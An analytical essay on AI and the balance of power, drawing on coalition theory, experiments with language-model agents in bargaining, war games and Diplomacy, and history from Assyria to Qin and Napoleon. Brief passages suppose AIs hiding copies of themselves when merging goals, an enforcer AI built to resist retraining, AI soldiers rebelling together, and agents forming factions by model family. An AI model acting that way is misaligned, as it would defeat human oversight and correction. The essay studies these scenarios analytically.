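Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Balance of Power* (December 2025) that economies of scale now outweigh the forces that used to limit them. Large organizations were clumsy, and their knowledge spread as workers changed jobs and competitors imitated their products. In his view, automation makes large organizations less clumsy, and companies can limit the spread of knowledge by letting customers use a technology without seeing how it works, as the developers of closed AI models do.

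One of his remedies is mandatory diffusion, which means using law or policy to spread knowledge. For example, a government can forbid contracts that stop engineers from joining a competitor, or require a common technical standard, as the European Union has done for phone chargers. For AI, this could mean requiring developers to publish older models after a fixed delay.

Buterin also favors adversarial interoperability, which means connecting to a platform without its owner's permission. For example, an independent app might let people read a social network's posts without using the company's own app. AI agents could make this easier. OpenAI's Operator types, clicks and scrolls in a web browser as a person would, so a site doesn't have to provide a special connection for it. But platforms can try to detect and block such agents, and courts may side with the platforms.

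These remedies work best inside a country. A government can force its companies to share, but nobody can force the American or Chinese government to do the same. A leading state might refuse to make its companies publish their technology because that would also help its foreign rivals, even though helping them would be good for plurality.

### Concentration so far

Most of the evidence on firm size reflects older information technology. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest firms' share of American retail sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. Across the American private sector, the top four firms' share has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s.

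Companies that invested heavily in information technology grew mainly in sales, not employees. If AI continues this trend, a company could become extremely powerful with a small staff, so employment figures would be a poor warning sign. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the evidence is consistent with their theory, but they caution that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. Rising concentration could also have other causes, such as mergers or weak antitrust enforcement.

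Investors seem to expect more concentration. The ten largest American companies accounted for about 38 percent of the stock market's value in 2025, double their share in 2010. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital investment that year, much of it on data centers. Few other companies could afford to compete at that scale, though the spending could lead to large losses if the expected demand never comes.

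No firm is yet close to dominating the world economy. No company earns as much as 1 percent of world GDP, according to *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025). A company that reached 1 percent would still have to double its share six times to pass half.

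## Coalitions against the strongest, and coalitions that shed members

Alliances can preserve a balance of power, because a state too weak to resist the leader alone may be able to do so with allies. But they can also destroy it, because the leader can have allies too, and a bloc that defeats everyone outside it may then turn on its own members.

### Balancing and why it fails

In Waltz's theory of international politics, states balance against the strongest power because each wants to survive and no world government protects them. They can balance internally, by building up their own strength (for example, by buying chips or training soldiers), or externally, by forming alliances. McCallion notes that alliances mattered less in the Cold War because no third state was strong enough to tip the balance between the superpowers. With more poles, they matter more. The partners don't have to like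 each other, as when the United States worked with communist China against the Soviet Union.

States have often failed to balance in time, partly because of free-riding. Suppose domination by the leader would cost each of ten equal states 10 percent of its income. Each can spend 1 percent of its income on a joint defense, and each contribution raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points. That saves each state an expected 0.5 percent of its income, or 5 percent of one state's income across all ten. All ten would gain if everyone paid, yet each does better by leaving it to the others. By McCallion's 2024 figures, the rest of NATO together had an economy about as large as that of the United States but spent half as much on defense.

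*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), a test of the advice that language models give to states, distinguishes such buck-passing from bandwagoning, which means siding with the strong power. Suppose a leader has 40 percent of all power and six other states have 10 percent each. The six can hold the leader off if they stay together. If one defects to the leader, the sides are even, and if a second follows, the leader's bloc has 60 percent. The first defectors can demand good terms because their support matters, while the last have nothing to offer, so a state that expects others to defect has reason to defect early.

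The leader can also win over a member or potential member of the coalition with a side deal. In 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union agreed to divide Poland, which kept the Soviet Union out of the coalition against Germany. Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later. A leading AI power could offer chips or access to its best closed model. Open models make the offer of access less tempting, because a follower that can download a model nearly as good has less reason to abandon its allies.

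Finally, a coalition may form too late. Suppose a leader has 30 percent of all power, and its strength doubles every year relative to everyone else's combined. It passes 50 percent after about 15 months. If the doubling takes three months instead, it passes 50 percent in less than four months, which leaves little time to negotiate an alliance, especially if the rivals first have to notice what is happening inside its data centers.

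Followers that publish their models give one another some of the benefits of a technology alliance without negotiating one. But they would still have to pool their chips, and free-riding remains a problem because each would rather download a model than pay to train one.

### Davidson's regress

A coalition strong enough to contain the leader may also be strong enough to dominate everyone else. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. Together, 51 of them would control more than half of all output, and they could outgrow the other 49 by trading only among themselves. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If the smallest possible majority broke away each time, the group would shrink to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2.

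People who foresaw this might refuse to take the first step, since almost all of the 51 would eventually be among the losers. Davidson gives four reasons why foresight might not stop them:

- They may accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, even though a successful coup sets a precedent for the next one.
- A shared ideology such as democracy may unite the bloc, and its members may expect that no smaller group will find an equally strong cause.
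- They may use AI to make a credible commitment never to split again.
- The majority may be a single country, whose government can stop any part of it from breaking away.

Davidson finds the second and fourth reasons the most convincing. The fourth is strong, but it applies only if one country has more than half of world output. Ideology is less reliable. China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969 even though both were communist.

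### Which coalitions hold together

Foresight can stop repeated expulsions at some group sizes but not others. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, present a general theory that covers their earlier model of power struggles within a ruling group. In that model, any coalition with more than half of the group's power can expel the rest, and the survivors share the benefits of ruling in proportion to their power. Nobody can make a binding promise to spare a partner later, so a farsighted actor won't join an expulsion if it would be expelled in the next one.

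A coalition is self-enforcing if no part of it can expel the rest and then hold together. One can work out which coalitions qualify by starting with the smallest. A single actor is self-enforcing, but two actors of unequal power are not, because the stronger has more than half of their combined power and can expel the weaker.

Suppose three actors have powers 3, 4 and 5. Any two are together stronger than the third, so they can expel it. But if the two weakest expelled the strongest, the actor with power 4 would then expel the actor with power 3. In every pair, the weaker partner would be expelled next, so it refuses to join, and all three actors survive.

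Suppose a fourth actor with a power of 6 joins them. The total is now 18, so an expulsion needs more than 9. Some pairs are strong enough, but no pair would last. Any three of the four are also strong enough, and every such trio is self-enforcing, because no member has more than half of the trio's power and every pair within it would break down. Actors 3, 4 and 5 each get their largest share in the trio without 6, because their partners there are the weakest. Together they have 12 units against 6, so they expel the strongest actor and then stop.

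This follows the paper's rule for choosing among coalitions. The paper's proofs assume that no two coalitions are equally strong, but here 3 and 6 together are as strong as 4 and 5 together. Changing the 6 to 6.1 removes the tie, and the same three survive.

The strongest actor isn't always the victim, however. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) gives the example of four actors with powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The weaker three have a combined power of 21, enough to expel the leader, but the second-strongest would then hold more than half of the remaining power and would expel the other two, so those two prefer to keep the leader. The leader can't expel anyone either, because its helpers know that it would then be strong enough to expel them too. If the third-strongest actor's power grew from 7 to 8.5, it and the weakest could together hold off the second-strongest, and the three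 of them would expel the leader.

An actor that frightens its potential allies might win them over by weakening itself. Polborn and Polborn cite Fan (2019), which extends the model so that actors can destroy some of their own power to make an alliance credible. If the leader in the last example had 18.5 units instead of 20, the second actor could scrap 1.5 of its 11. The other two would then be safe with it, and the three could still defeat the leader. A holder of AI could scrap chips while inspectors watched. Deleting a model would be less convincing, because the holder might have kept a copy.

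The same reasoning makes Davidson's regress more precise. If all actors are almost equally strong, a group of three is safe, as before. Groups of four, five or six are not, because three of their members can form a majority that holds together. A group of seven is safe again, because three members are too few to form a majority and any larger majority would itself break up. The next safe sizes are 15, 31 and 63.

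In a group of 100, a majority of 51 would not last, because 31 of its members could expel the other 20. But 63 could expel 37 and then stop. Foresight prevents the collapse to two actors but not the first expulsion. If the group had started with 63 actors, foresight would have prevented that too. Similarly, six nearly equal poles would fall to three, but if there were a seventh, all seven would remain. These numbers depend on everyone knowing everyone's strength and the stronger side always winning, so they are not a guide to how many AI powers the world needs. They do show that equally selfish and farsighted actors may keep or destroy a balance depending on how many there are and how strength is divided among them.

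Easier defense doesn't always make every actor safer. In the trio of 3, 4 and 5, suppose an expulsion requires more than 60 percent of the group's power instead of more than half. Then 4 and 5, with 75 percent, can still expel 3. Afterwards 5 has only 56 percent of the remaining power, which is no longer enough to expel 4. The higher requirement therefore removes 4's reason for refusing to join 5 against 3. To protect all three, the requirement would have to rise to more than 75 percent.

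The arrival of an outsider can also lead a coalition to drop a member. In an appendix, Acemoglu and colleagues let the same trio admit an outsider with a power of 4.5. The actors with powers of 3 and 4 then replace the one with a power of 5, because a weaker partner leaves each of them with a larger share. Open release could have the same effect if it produced more holders strong enough to replace a partner.

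### When either side might win

Polborn and Polborn change two of these assumptions but still have losers drop out permanently. In their model, the weaker side can win by luck, with odds given by the ratio formula with decisiveness m, and an actor can start a fight without first agreeing on a coalition.

This makes the trio of 3, 4 and 5 much less secure. If m is 2, then 4 and 5 can attack 3 together and win 90 percent of the time. Both know that 5 will then attack 4 and probably destroy it. But 4 still joins the alliance, because it has about a 35 percent chance of ending up with everything, slightly better than its peaceful share of 33 percent.

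At higher decisiveness that alliance is no longer worthwhile, but there is another danger. If m is 5, actor 4 can attack actor 5 without first securing an ally. Actor 3 would have preferred peace, which gave it a 25 percent share. Once the attack begins, it has about a 10 percent chance of coming out on top if it stays out, since it will probably have to face actor 5 alone, and a 16 percent chance if it helps actor 4. It therefore helps, which raises actor 4's chance of winning everything to 68 percent. With these three powers, some actor can gain by attacking at every value of m above one.

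Polborn and Polborn find that stable trios are rare. They need large differences in power among all three members and a level of decisiveness that is neither too low nor too high. Once a fight starts, a single winner eventually emerges, because two survivors don't stay at peace unless m is exactly one. In Rome's Second Triumvirate, for example, Octavian removed Lepidus, the weakest of the three, in 36 BC while Mark Antony stood aside, and then defeated Antony.

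Polborn and Polborn model struggles inside a regime and don't intend their model as a direct account of war between states. It leaves out payments to avoid a fight, and states with nuclear weapons are much harder to remove than members of a junta. For holders of capable AI without nuclear weapons, the model is a reason to doubt that mutual distrust will keep the peace as reliably as it does in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues.

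### What binding commitments would change

In both models, nobody can make a binding promise about the future. AI might change this. It would make allies easier to monitor, so a coalition could catch free riders and notice early if a member was preparing to defect. A holder could also let its partners test the AI that makes its decisions and see how it responds to a chance to betray them. An open model makes such tests easy, but the partners would still need proof that the model they tested was the one making the decisions.

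Wei Dai has suggested that AIs could commit more completely by merging their goals. If one AI wants factories and another wants forests, they could build a successor that gives 60 percent weight to the first goal and 40 percent to the second, then hand over their resources to it. If they built it together, neither would have to trust the other's code. They would still have to make sure that neither was holding back resources or hiding a copy of itself.

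Another possibility is to build an enforcer. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, AIs from the United States and China jointly design a new AI whose first duty is to enforce the treaty between the two countries. Later orders and attempts to retrain the AI cannot override that duty.

Trustworthy promises can make a balance of power less safe. The trio of 3, 4 and 5 survived only because its members couldn't make them. If 3 and 4 could bind themselves never to fight each other, they would expel 5, raising 3's share from 25 to 43 percent and 4's from 33 to 57 percent. If victory is certain and the winners divide everything in proportion to their power, the winners gain whenever the war destroys less than the victim's share of the total, which is 42 percent here. A victim that can retaliate with nuclear weapons might do that much damage, but most holders of AI could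 not.

A bloc bound in this way would be a single power for most purposes. *The Countries' Relation Formation Problem* (2017) models how countries allocate power. It proves that, in this model, a group of mutual friends stronger than all other countries combined acts toward outsiders exactly as one country with their total power would. Davidson's regress would stop after the first step, and the world would be unipolar.

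The same technology can keep the world multipolar if all the poles use it to promise to jointly resist any attack on a member. Which kind of pact they make depends largely on whether they already know who would be left out. Once 3 and 4 know that they can form a majority, each gains more from excluding 5 than from protecting it. But suppose three equal powers don't yet know which two would unite. Each has a two in three chance of ending up with half of everything, which is worth one third on average, the same as it has now. Any damage from war then makes the universal pact the better choice. The poles therefore have the most reason to protect one another early, before a majority can commit to an alliance against the rest.

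A pact also has to survive changes in its members' strength. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) assumes that a coalition acts as one player once it has signed an agreement, and that its members never renegotiate how they divide the gains. It notes that renegotiation would probably change its results on whether everyone eventually joins. Holders of AI could face intense pressure to renegotiate, because a member whose power doubled after signing would want a larger share or a way out.

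An enforcer can hold a coalition's members to their promises, but somebody has to control the enforcer. If a majority can change its orders, that majority can switch off the protection and then expel the other members. If nobody can change them, the enforcer may itself become the single dominant power. Plurality is safest when the enforcer has a narrow task, such as detecting and stopping attacks, when every member must approve any change to that task, and when the members together keep enough power to defeat the enforcer. However, requiring unanimity also lets one member block the correction of a mistake.

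### Experiments with AI agents

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) compared majority rule with unanimity. GPT-4.1 played three representatives, each told to get the best result for its own group. In games where the groups' interests conflicted, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, and every one of them left one group worse off than no deal would have. Only two offers passed under unanimity, and both benefited every group.

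The agents often missed deals that would have helped all three. In 60 later games with a different model, one representative stood to lose from the plan that was best for the proposer, and that representative always asked for a plan that would benefit everyone. Under unanimity, such a plan passed in only six games. When the proposer could also see how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Showing the proposer this count thus made unanimity much less of an obstacle to such deals, though only in simple games with known payoffs and one final offer.

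In Chupilkin (2026), *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, AI agents chose each round whether to attack or do nothing. War broke out in 65 percent of two-agent games and 81 percent of three-agent games. When two agents could send public messages, the rate fell to 42.5 percent, even though the messages weren't binding.

Part of the increase comes simply from having a third agent. If every agent attacked independently and at the same rate in both versions, the figure would rise from 65 to about 79 percent. The attacks weren't fully independent, so the third agent may also have made the others more fearful. But the three agents couldn't talk, and any attack ended the game, so they couldn't form an alliance, and the result shows little about whether balancing works.

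The board game Diplomacy comes closer, since its seven players negotiate, make alliances and betray one another. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had language models play it and recorded whether each player regarded the others as allies or enemies. A player's relations with the others typically worsened as its military grew, as balance-of-power theory would predict. But OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the others even when its military was large. It may have given up some gains to do this, by not attacking its friends. Its advantage over another strong model, Kimi-K2, was clear when the players couldn't negotiate and nearly vanished when they could. All six opponents ran on the same small model, and stronger players might have been harder to reassure.

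AI agents may also choose allies for reasons that have nothing to do with power. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put 9 to 25 agents from several families of open models into games where the whole group succeeded or failed together. In one game the agents elected a leader, and in another they voted members out one at a time. When the agents could see which family each belonged to, they split into factions along family lines, although the rules didn't reward this. The split was sharpest in the expulsion game.

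The factions followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled the labels so that they no longer matched the real models, or replaced them with colors. Without labels, the factions disappeared. Two states whose negotiating agents carry the same model's name might therefore find it easier to ally, and they could leave out a state that used a different model.

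## How often systems of many states have stayed plural

Games among AI agents last a few hours, but states have formed and broken coalitions for thousands of years. Waltz and other balance-of-power theorists drew mainly on Europe since about 1500, where every bid to dominate the continent failed. Older and more distant systems test the theory more fairly, because it wasn't designed to fit them.

### How common domination has been

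*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) reports eight case studies spanning more than 2,000 years and finds no general tendency toward balance. The cases are Assyria and its neighbors (900–600 BC), the Greek cities facing Persia in the fifth century BC, the Greek states around 200 BC, the Roman Republic and its empire, India (about 600–232 BC), China (656–221 BC), the Americas (AD 1400–1800) and East Asia (AD 1300–1900).

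Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in the companion book *The Balance of Power in World History*, count a system as hierarchic if one state dominates most of it politically and militarily. Effective control of another state's foreign policy counts as hegemony over that state, so the dominant state doesn't have to conquer everyone. A state can meet this standard without being strong enough to defeat all the others together, so some of the systems they class as hierarchic may have contained a coalition that could still have resisted.

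They count an alliance as balancing only if it aims to stop the potential hegemon, so a state that sides with the strongest power against a local rival is bandwagoning. Their cases repeatedly ended in hegemony, so they also checked whether states had tried to balance, since the theory could be right about what states attempt even if it is wrong about the outcome.

The eight cases seem to lean further toward domination than history as a whole. The book also surveys more than forty systems over 7,500 years, and Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019) summarizes its finding that balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common. Most systems moved toward domination by one power over time, and Europe was unusual in avoiding it. The summary overstates China's unity, though, by claiming that China never broke up again after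 its unification in 221 BC. Three kingdoms divided it in the third century AD, as did rival states for most of the fourth to sixth centuries.

Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, which summarizes a review of four books on the subject, concludes that this kind of evidence refutes the stronger versions of the theory. The evidence is compatible with a weaker version in which states often balance but nothing guarantees that the system stays balanced.

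### Holding what a state has conquered

Kaufman and colleagues emphasize how well a state can govern the places it conquers, a factor that balance-of-power theory mostly ignores. Empires grew larger and lasted longer when their rulers found better ways to administer them and to move messages and people. If a conqueror can turn new land into taxes and soldiers, each victory makes the next one easier.

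Poor administration can strongly limit an empire's size. Suppose an empire can conquer one province every two years, and each province it holds has a 5 percent chance of breaking away in any year. It stops growing at about ten provinces, where its losses match its gains. If better administration cuts the chance of a breakaway to 1 percent, the limit rises to about 50. In a system of 40 provinces, that improvement could let the empire absorb all its rivals instead of having to coexist with them.

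New states at the edges, by contrast, helped keep systems plural. An expanding empire puts pressure on the tribes along its border, which gives them a reason to organize as states. Trade or war can also draw in outside powers, as it did with Russia and the United States in modern Europe, where they helped stop states at the center from taking over.

Geography had no consistent effect in these cases. The Aegean was an obstacle to Persia, but Rome used the whole Mediterranean as a route for its ships. City-states survived on the plains of Mesopotamia as well as in the mountains of Greece, and the mountains of Iran didn't stop the Medes from uniting.

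### The Near East, decade by decade

*The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500–700 BC* (Wilkinson 2004) classifies one system every ten years, beginning when the Egyptian and Mesopotamian networks of states merged. It comes closer to showing how long plurality lasts and whether it can return, which a count of outcomes doesn't show. Of the 81 snapshots, 36 show more than three great powers, 15 show three and 6 show two. The other 24 show a single leading power, usually Assyria or Egypt, though no state ever ruled the whole system.

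The system was plural about 70 percent of the time. It went from plural to dominated eight times and back seven times. On average, plural periods lasted about 70 years and dominated ones about 30. In any decade, a plural system had roughly a 14 percent chance of becoming dominated, which implies about a 64 percent chance of staying plural for three decades. A dominated system had about a 30 percent chance per decade of becoming plural.

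These rates are rough because they rest on fifteen changes that one scholar identified from patchy records, many of which are victorious kings' boasts. Wilkinson also calls the stopping point of 700 BC arbitrary, and a later one would make plurality look less stable. Babylonia and the Medes destroyed Assyria by 609 BC, but within a century Persia had conquered nearly the whole region.

Coalitions did little to restore plurality. In the 850s BC, several Syrian states and Egypt joined forces against Assyria, but their alliance broke up about a decade later. Assyria remained dominant until a revolt within its own dynasty began in 827. Earlier, internal rebellions had weakened the Hittites, and Egypt had lost its lead when its rulers turned to reforms and disputes at home. One exception came in 720, when Elam helped a Babylonian revolt defeat Assyria, but Assyria had recovered its position by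 710.

### How Qin conquered China

In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, the political scientist Hui (2004) asks why China ended up under one ruler in 221 BC when early modern Europe, which had similar wars and alliances, did not. Of the two opposed logics she describes, the logic of balancing protects the weak because states ally against a rising power and because expansion gets harder the further it goes. For example, if an army lost 10 percent of its remaining strength every 100 kilometers, it would have about 35 percent left after 1,000 kilometers. To match a defender fighting at home, it would have to start out nearly three times as strong.

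The logic of domination consists of ways to overcome these obstacles. A conqueror can divide its opponents with separate deals, deceive and massacre them, and reform its own government to raise more soldiers and taxes. Hui calls the last of these self-strengthening reform and considers it the most important, because it makes a state stronger and makes conquest easier.

For three centuries, the Chinese system behaved much as Waltz would expect. An alliance led by the state of Qi checked Chu in 656 BC, and Jin checked Chu again in 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506, overextended itself and fell to its neighbor Yue. Wei's attacks on Zhao and Han failed after Qi intervened.

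Qin was one of the weaker great powers until it began its reforms in 356 BC. It copied most of them from earlier leaders, especially Wei, but applied them more thoroughly. It removed the nobility from government and built a hierarchy of officials that reached individual households. It gave land to registered men, taxed them heavily and conscripted them. It rewarded victory and punished desertion with penalties as severe as death. Between 656 and 357, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers. From 356 to 221, it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those 51.

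The other six powers rarely united against Qin. Alliances responded only eight times to Qin's 51 wars, and Qin defeated or broke up five of those alliances. The six also fought one another in 27 wars over the same period. Until 284 BC, Qi looked at least as dangerous as Qin, and by the time Qin was clearly the main threat, the others had badly weakened each other.

Qin exploited this with bribes and lies. In 312 it offered Chu 600 *li* of land to abandon its alliance with Qi, then handed over 6. In 260 it bribed Zhao's officials to dismiss a capable commander and crushed the army he had led. Qin killed large numbers of captured soldiers so that its victims couldn't recover, and it took territory piece by piece, using each gain as a base for the next attack.

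By 257 BCE, Qin held about half the system's territory, and Hui judges that its six rivals together could no longer match its strength. An alliance under a single commander still defeated Qin in 247. Qin then bribed officials in Wei to spread rumors about the commander. The king of Wei dismissed him, and no effective alliance formed again. Between 230 and 221, Qin conquered the six states one after another.

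### Why Europe stayed plural

Hui argues that Europe stayed plural because its would-be conquerors were badly organized. France and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous rates and sold government offices. These methods, which she calls self-weakening expedients, raised armies quickly but left rulers with less revenue and control later. Soldiers mutinied when their pay ran out, and neither side could decisively defeat the other. Even rulers who won wars could seldom govern the land they had taken.

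Revolutionary France did away with much of this. It conscripted its citizens, reformed its taxes and promoted officers by merit, and by 1810 Napoleon was close to dominating the continent. But his opponents could see how dangerous the new France was, and Britain could borrow enough to pay for coalitions against him. He also relied on allies for about half of the 600,000 soldiers he sent into Russia in 1812, and many of those allies later turned on him. Qin raised all of the 600,000 soldiers it sent against Chu from its own population, even though France may have had more people than all the warring Chinese states together.

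Hui rejects some simpler explanations. China also had mountains and great rivers. She argues that artillery hardly favored defenders more than ancient weapons did, and that the Chinese states were more like France and England, separate countries within a common civilization, than like parts of a ready-made nation.

Castro, in *The Chinese Case Against Balance of Power*, a review of her later book, objects that power is relative, so if every state reforms, none should find it easier to conquer the others. The argument also risks being circular, since the best sign that a state has strengthened itself is that it wins. The Swiss cantons could never have dominated Europe, however well they governed themselves. Castro thinks Luxembourg survived beside France and Germany partly because European states had come to accept the idea of sovereignty.

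The objection about relative power is strong for battles but weaker for what happens afterwards. Qin could turn defeated states into prefectures partly because they already had working tax offices and officials. Good administration on both sides may leave the odds in battle unchanged but still make victory more valuable. But the comparison can't prove this, because it has only two cases, which differ in many other ways.

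### Simulated systems of states

Computer models let researchers run the same history many times. Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka built an early one in the 1970s, in which states on a map of hexagons could fight for territory, and Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll later developed the approach. Lars-Erik Cederman's *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997) also models states that grow by conquest. Castro cites it to support the argument that weak states can make an empire more likely by giving a conqueror easy targets.

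In models of this kind, luck alone can leave a single winner if each victor absorbs the loser, as it can in repeated fair bets. Many states can survive only if conquest stops at some point or large states sometimes break up.

Over the long run, ending domination matters as much as preventing it. At the rates from Wilkinson's data, a system would be plural about 68 percent of the time. If domination had only a 3 percent chance of ending in any decade, that share would fall to 18 percent, even if plural systems were no more likely to become dominated.

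*Survival of the Weakest* models societies that evolve through conflict. The result can be either a hegemony or a lasting balance of power, even though societies that exploit their people have the advantage in a direct fight. How often a simulated world stays plural depends on the rules its designer chose, so the frequencies mean little unless they are compared with real history. *Rome as a Hegemon* (Lyall, Brizhinev and Bradbury, 2020) assembled data on seven centuries of Roman power to check a general model of how hegemony arises.

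### What might carry over to AI

Distance, administration and loyalty limited past conquerors, and AI could weaken all three limits. Distance would matter less in cyberspace, where attacks are as strong far away as they are nearby, but drone armies would still need fuel, bases and spare parts.

AI may change the administration of conquered territory more. A conqueror with enough computing power could read a defeated country's tax records, translate its laws and supervise its officials within days. If the defeated government already ran on a widely used open model, the conqueror might find its systems especially easy to take over, much as Qin benefited from its victims' bureaucracies. But the population could still hide assets, destroy records and refuse to work.

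Disloyalty would be the most serious check to lose, since rebellion and civil war did more than coalitions to end domination in the ancient Near East. Obedient AI officials and soldiers might end provincial revolts, but not necessarily struggles over who controls the central government, like the one that weakened Assyria in 827 BC. Two heirs who each controlled half of an AI army could still fight a civil war. If the AI systems weren't reliably obedient, they might all rebel together, which human governors rarely managed.

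Qin's rise shows the danger of relying too heavily on copying to keep a system of states balanced. Its methods were known, and its rivals had used many of them first. Copying preserved the balance for a long time by helping weak states catch up, but then it helped one of them overtake the rest. Openly published AI models could likewise help a state that already has the chips and the organization to use them better than their developers do. Holders of AI may also have much less time to respond than Qin's rivals, who had more than a century.

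New entrants are harder to count on now than they were in the European system, because no great power remains outside the present one. Any new pole would have to grow out of a smaller state or a company.

None of the ancient or early modern states had nuclear weapons. If Chu and Zhao had been able to destroy Qin's cities, Qin's final conquests of 230 to 221 BC would probably have been too dangerous to attempt. Nuclear weapons would have been less useful against Qin's earlier method of taking one district at a time, since few rulers would risk their own destruction over one district. A modern leader could try something similar by taking over markets, suppliers and allies one at a time.
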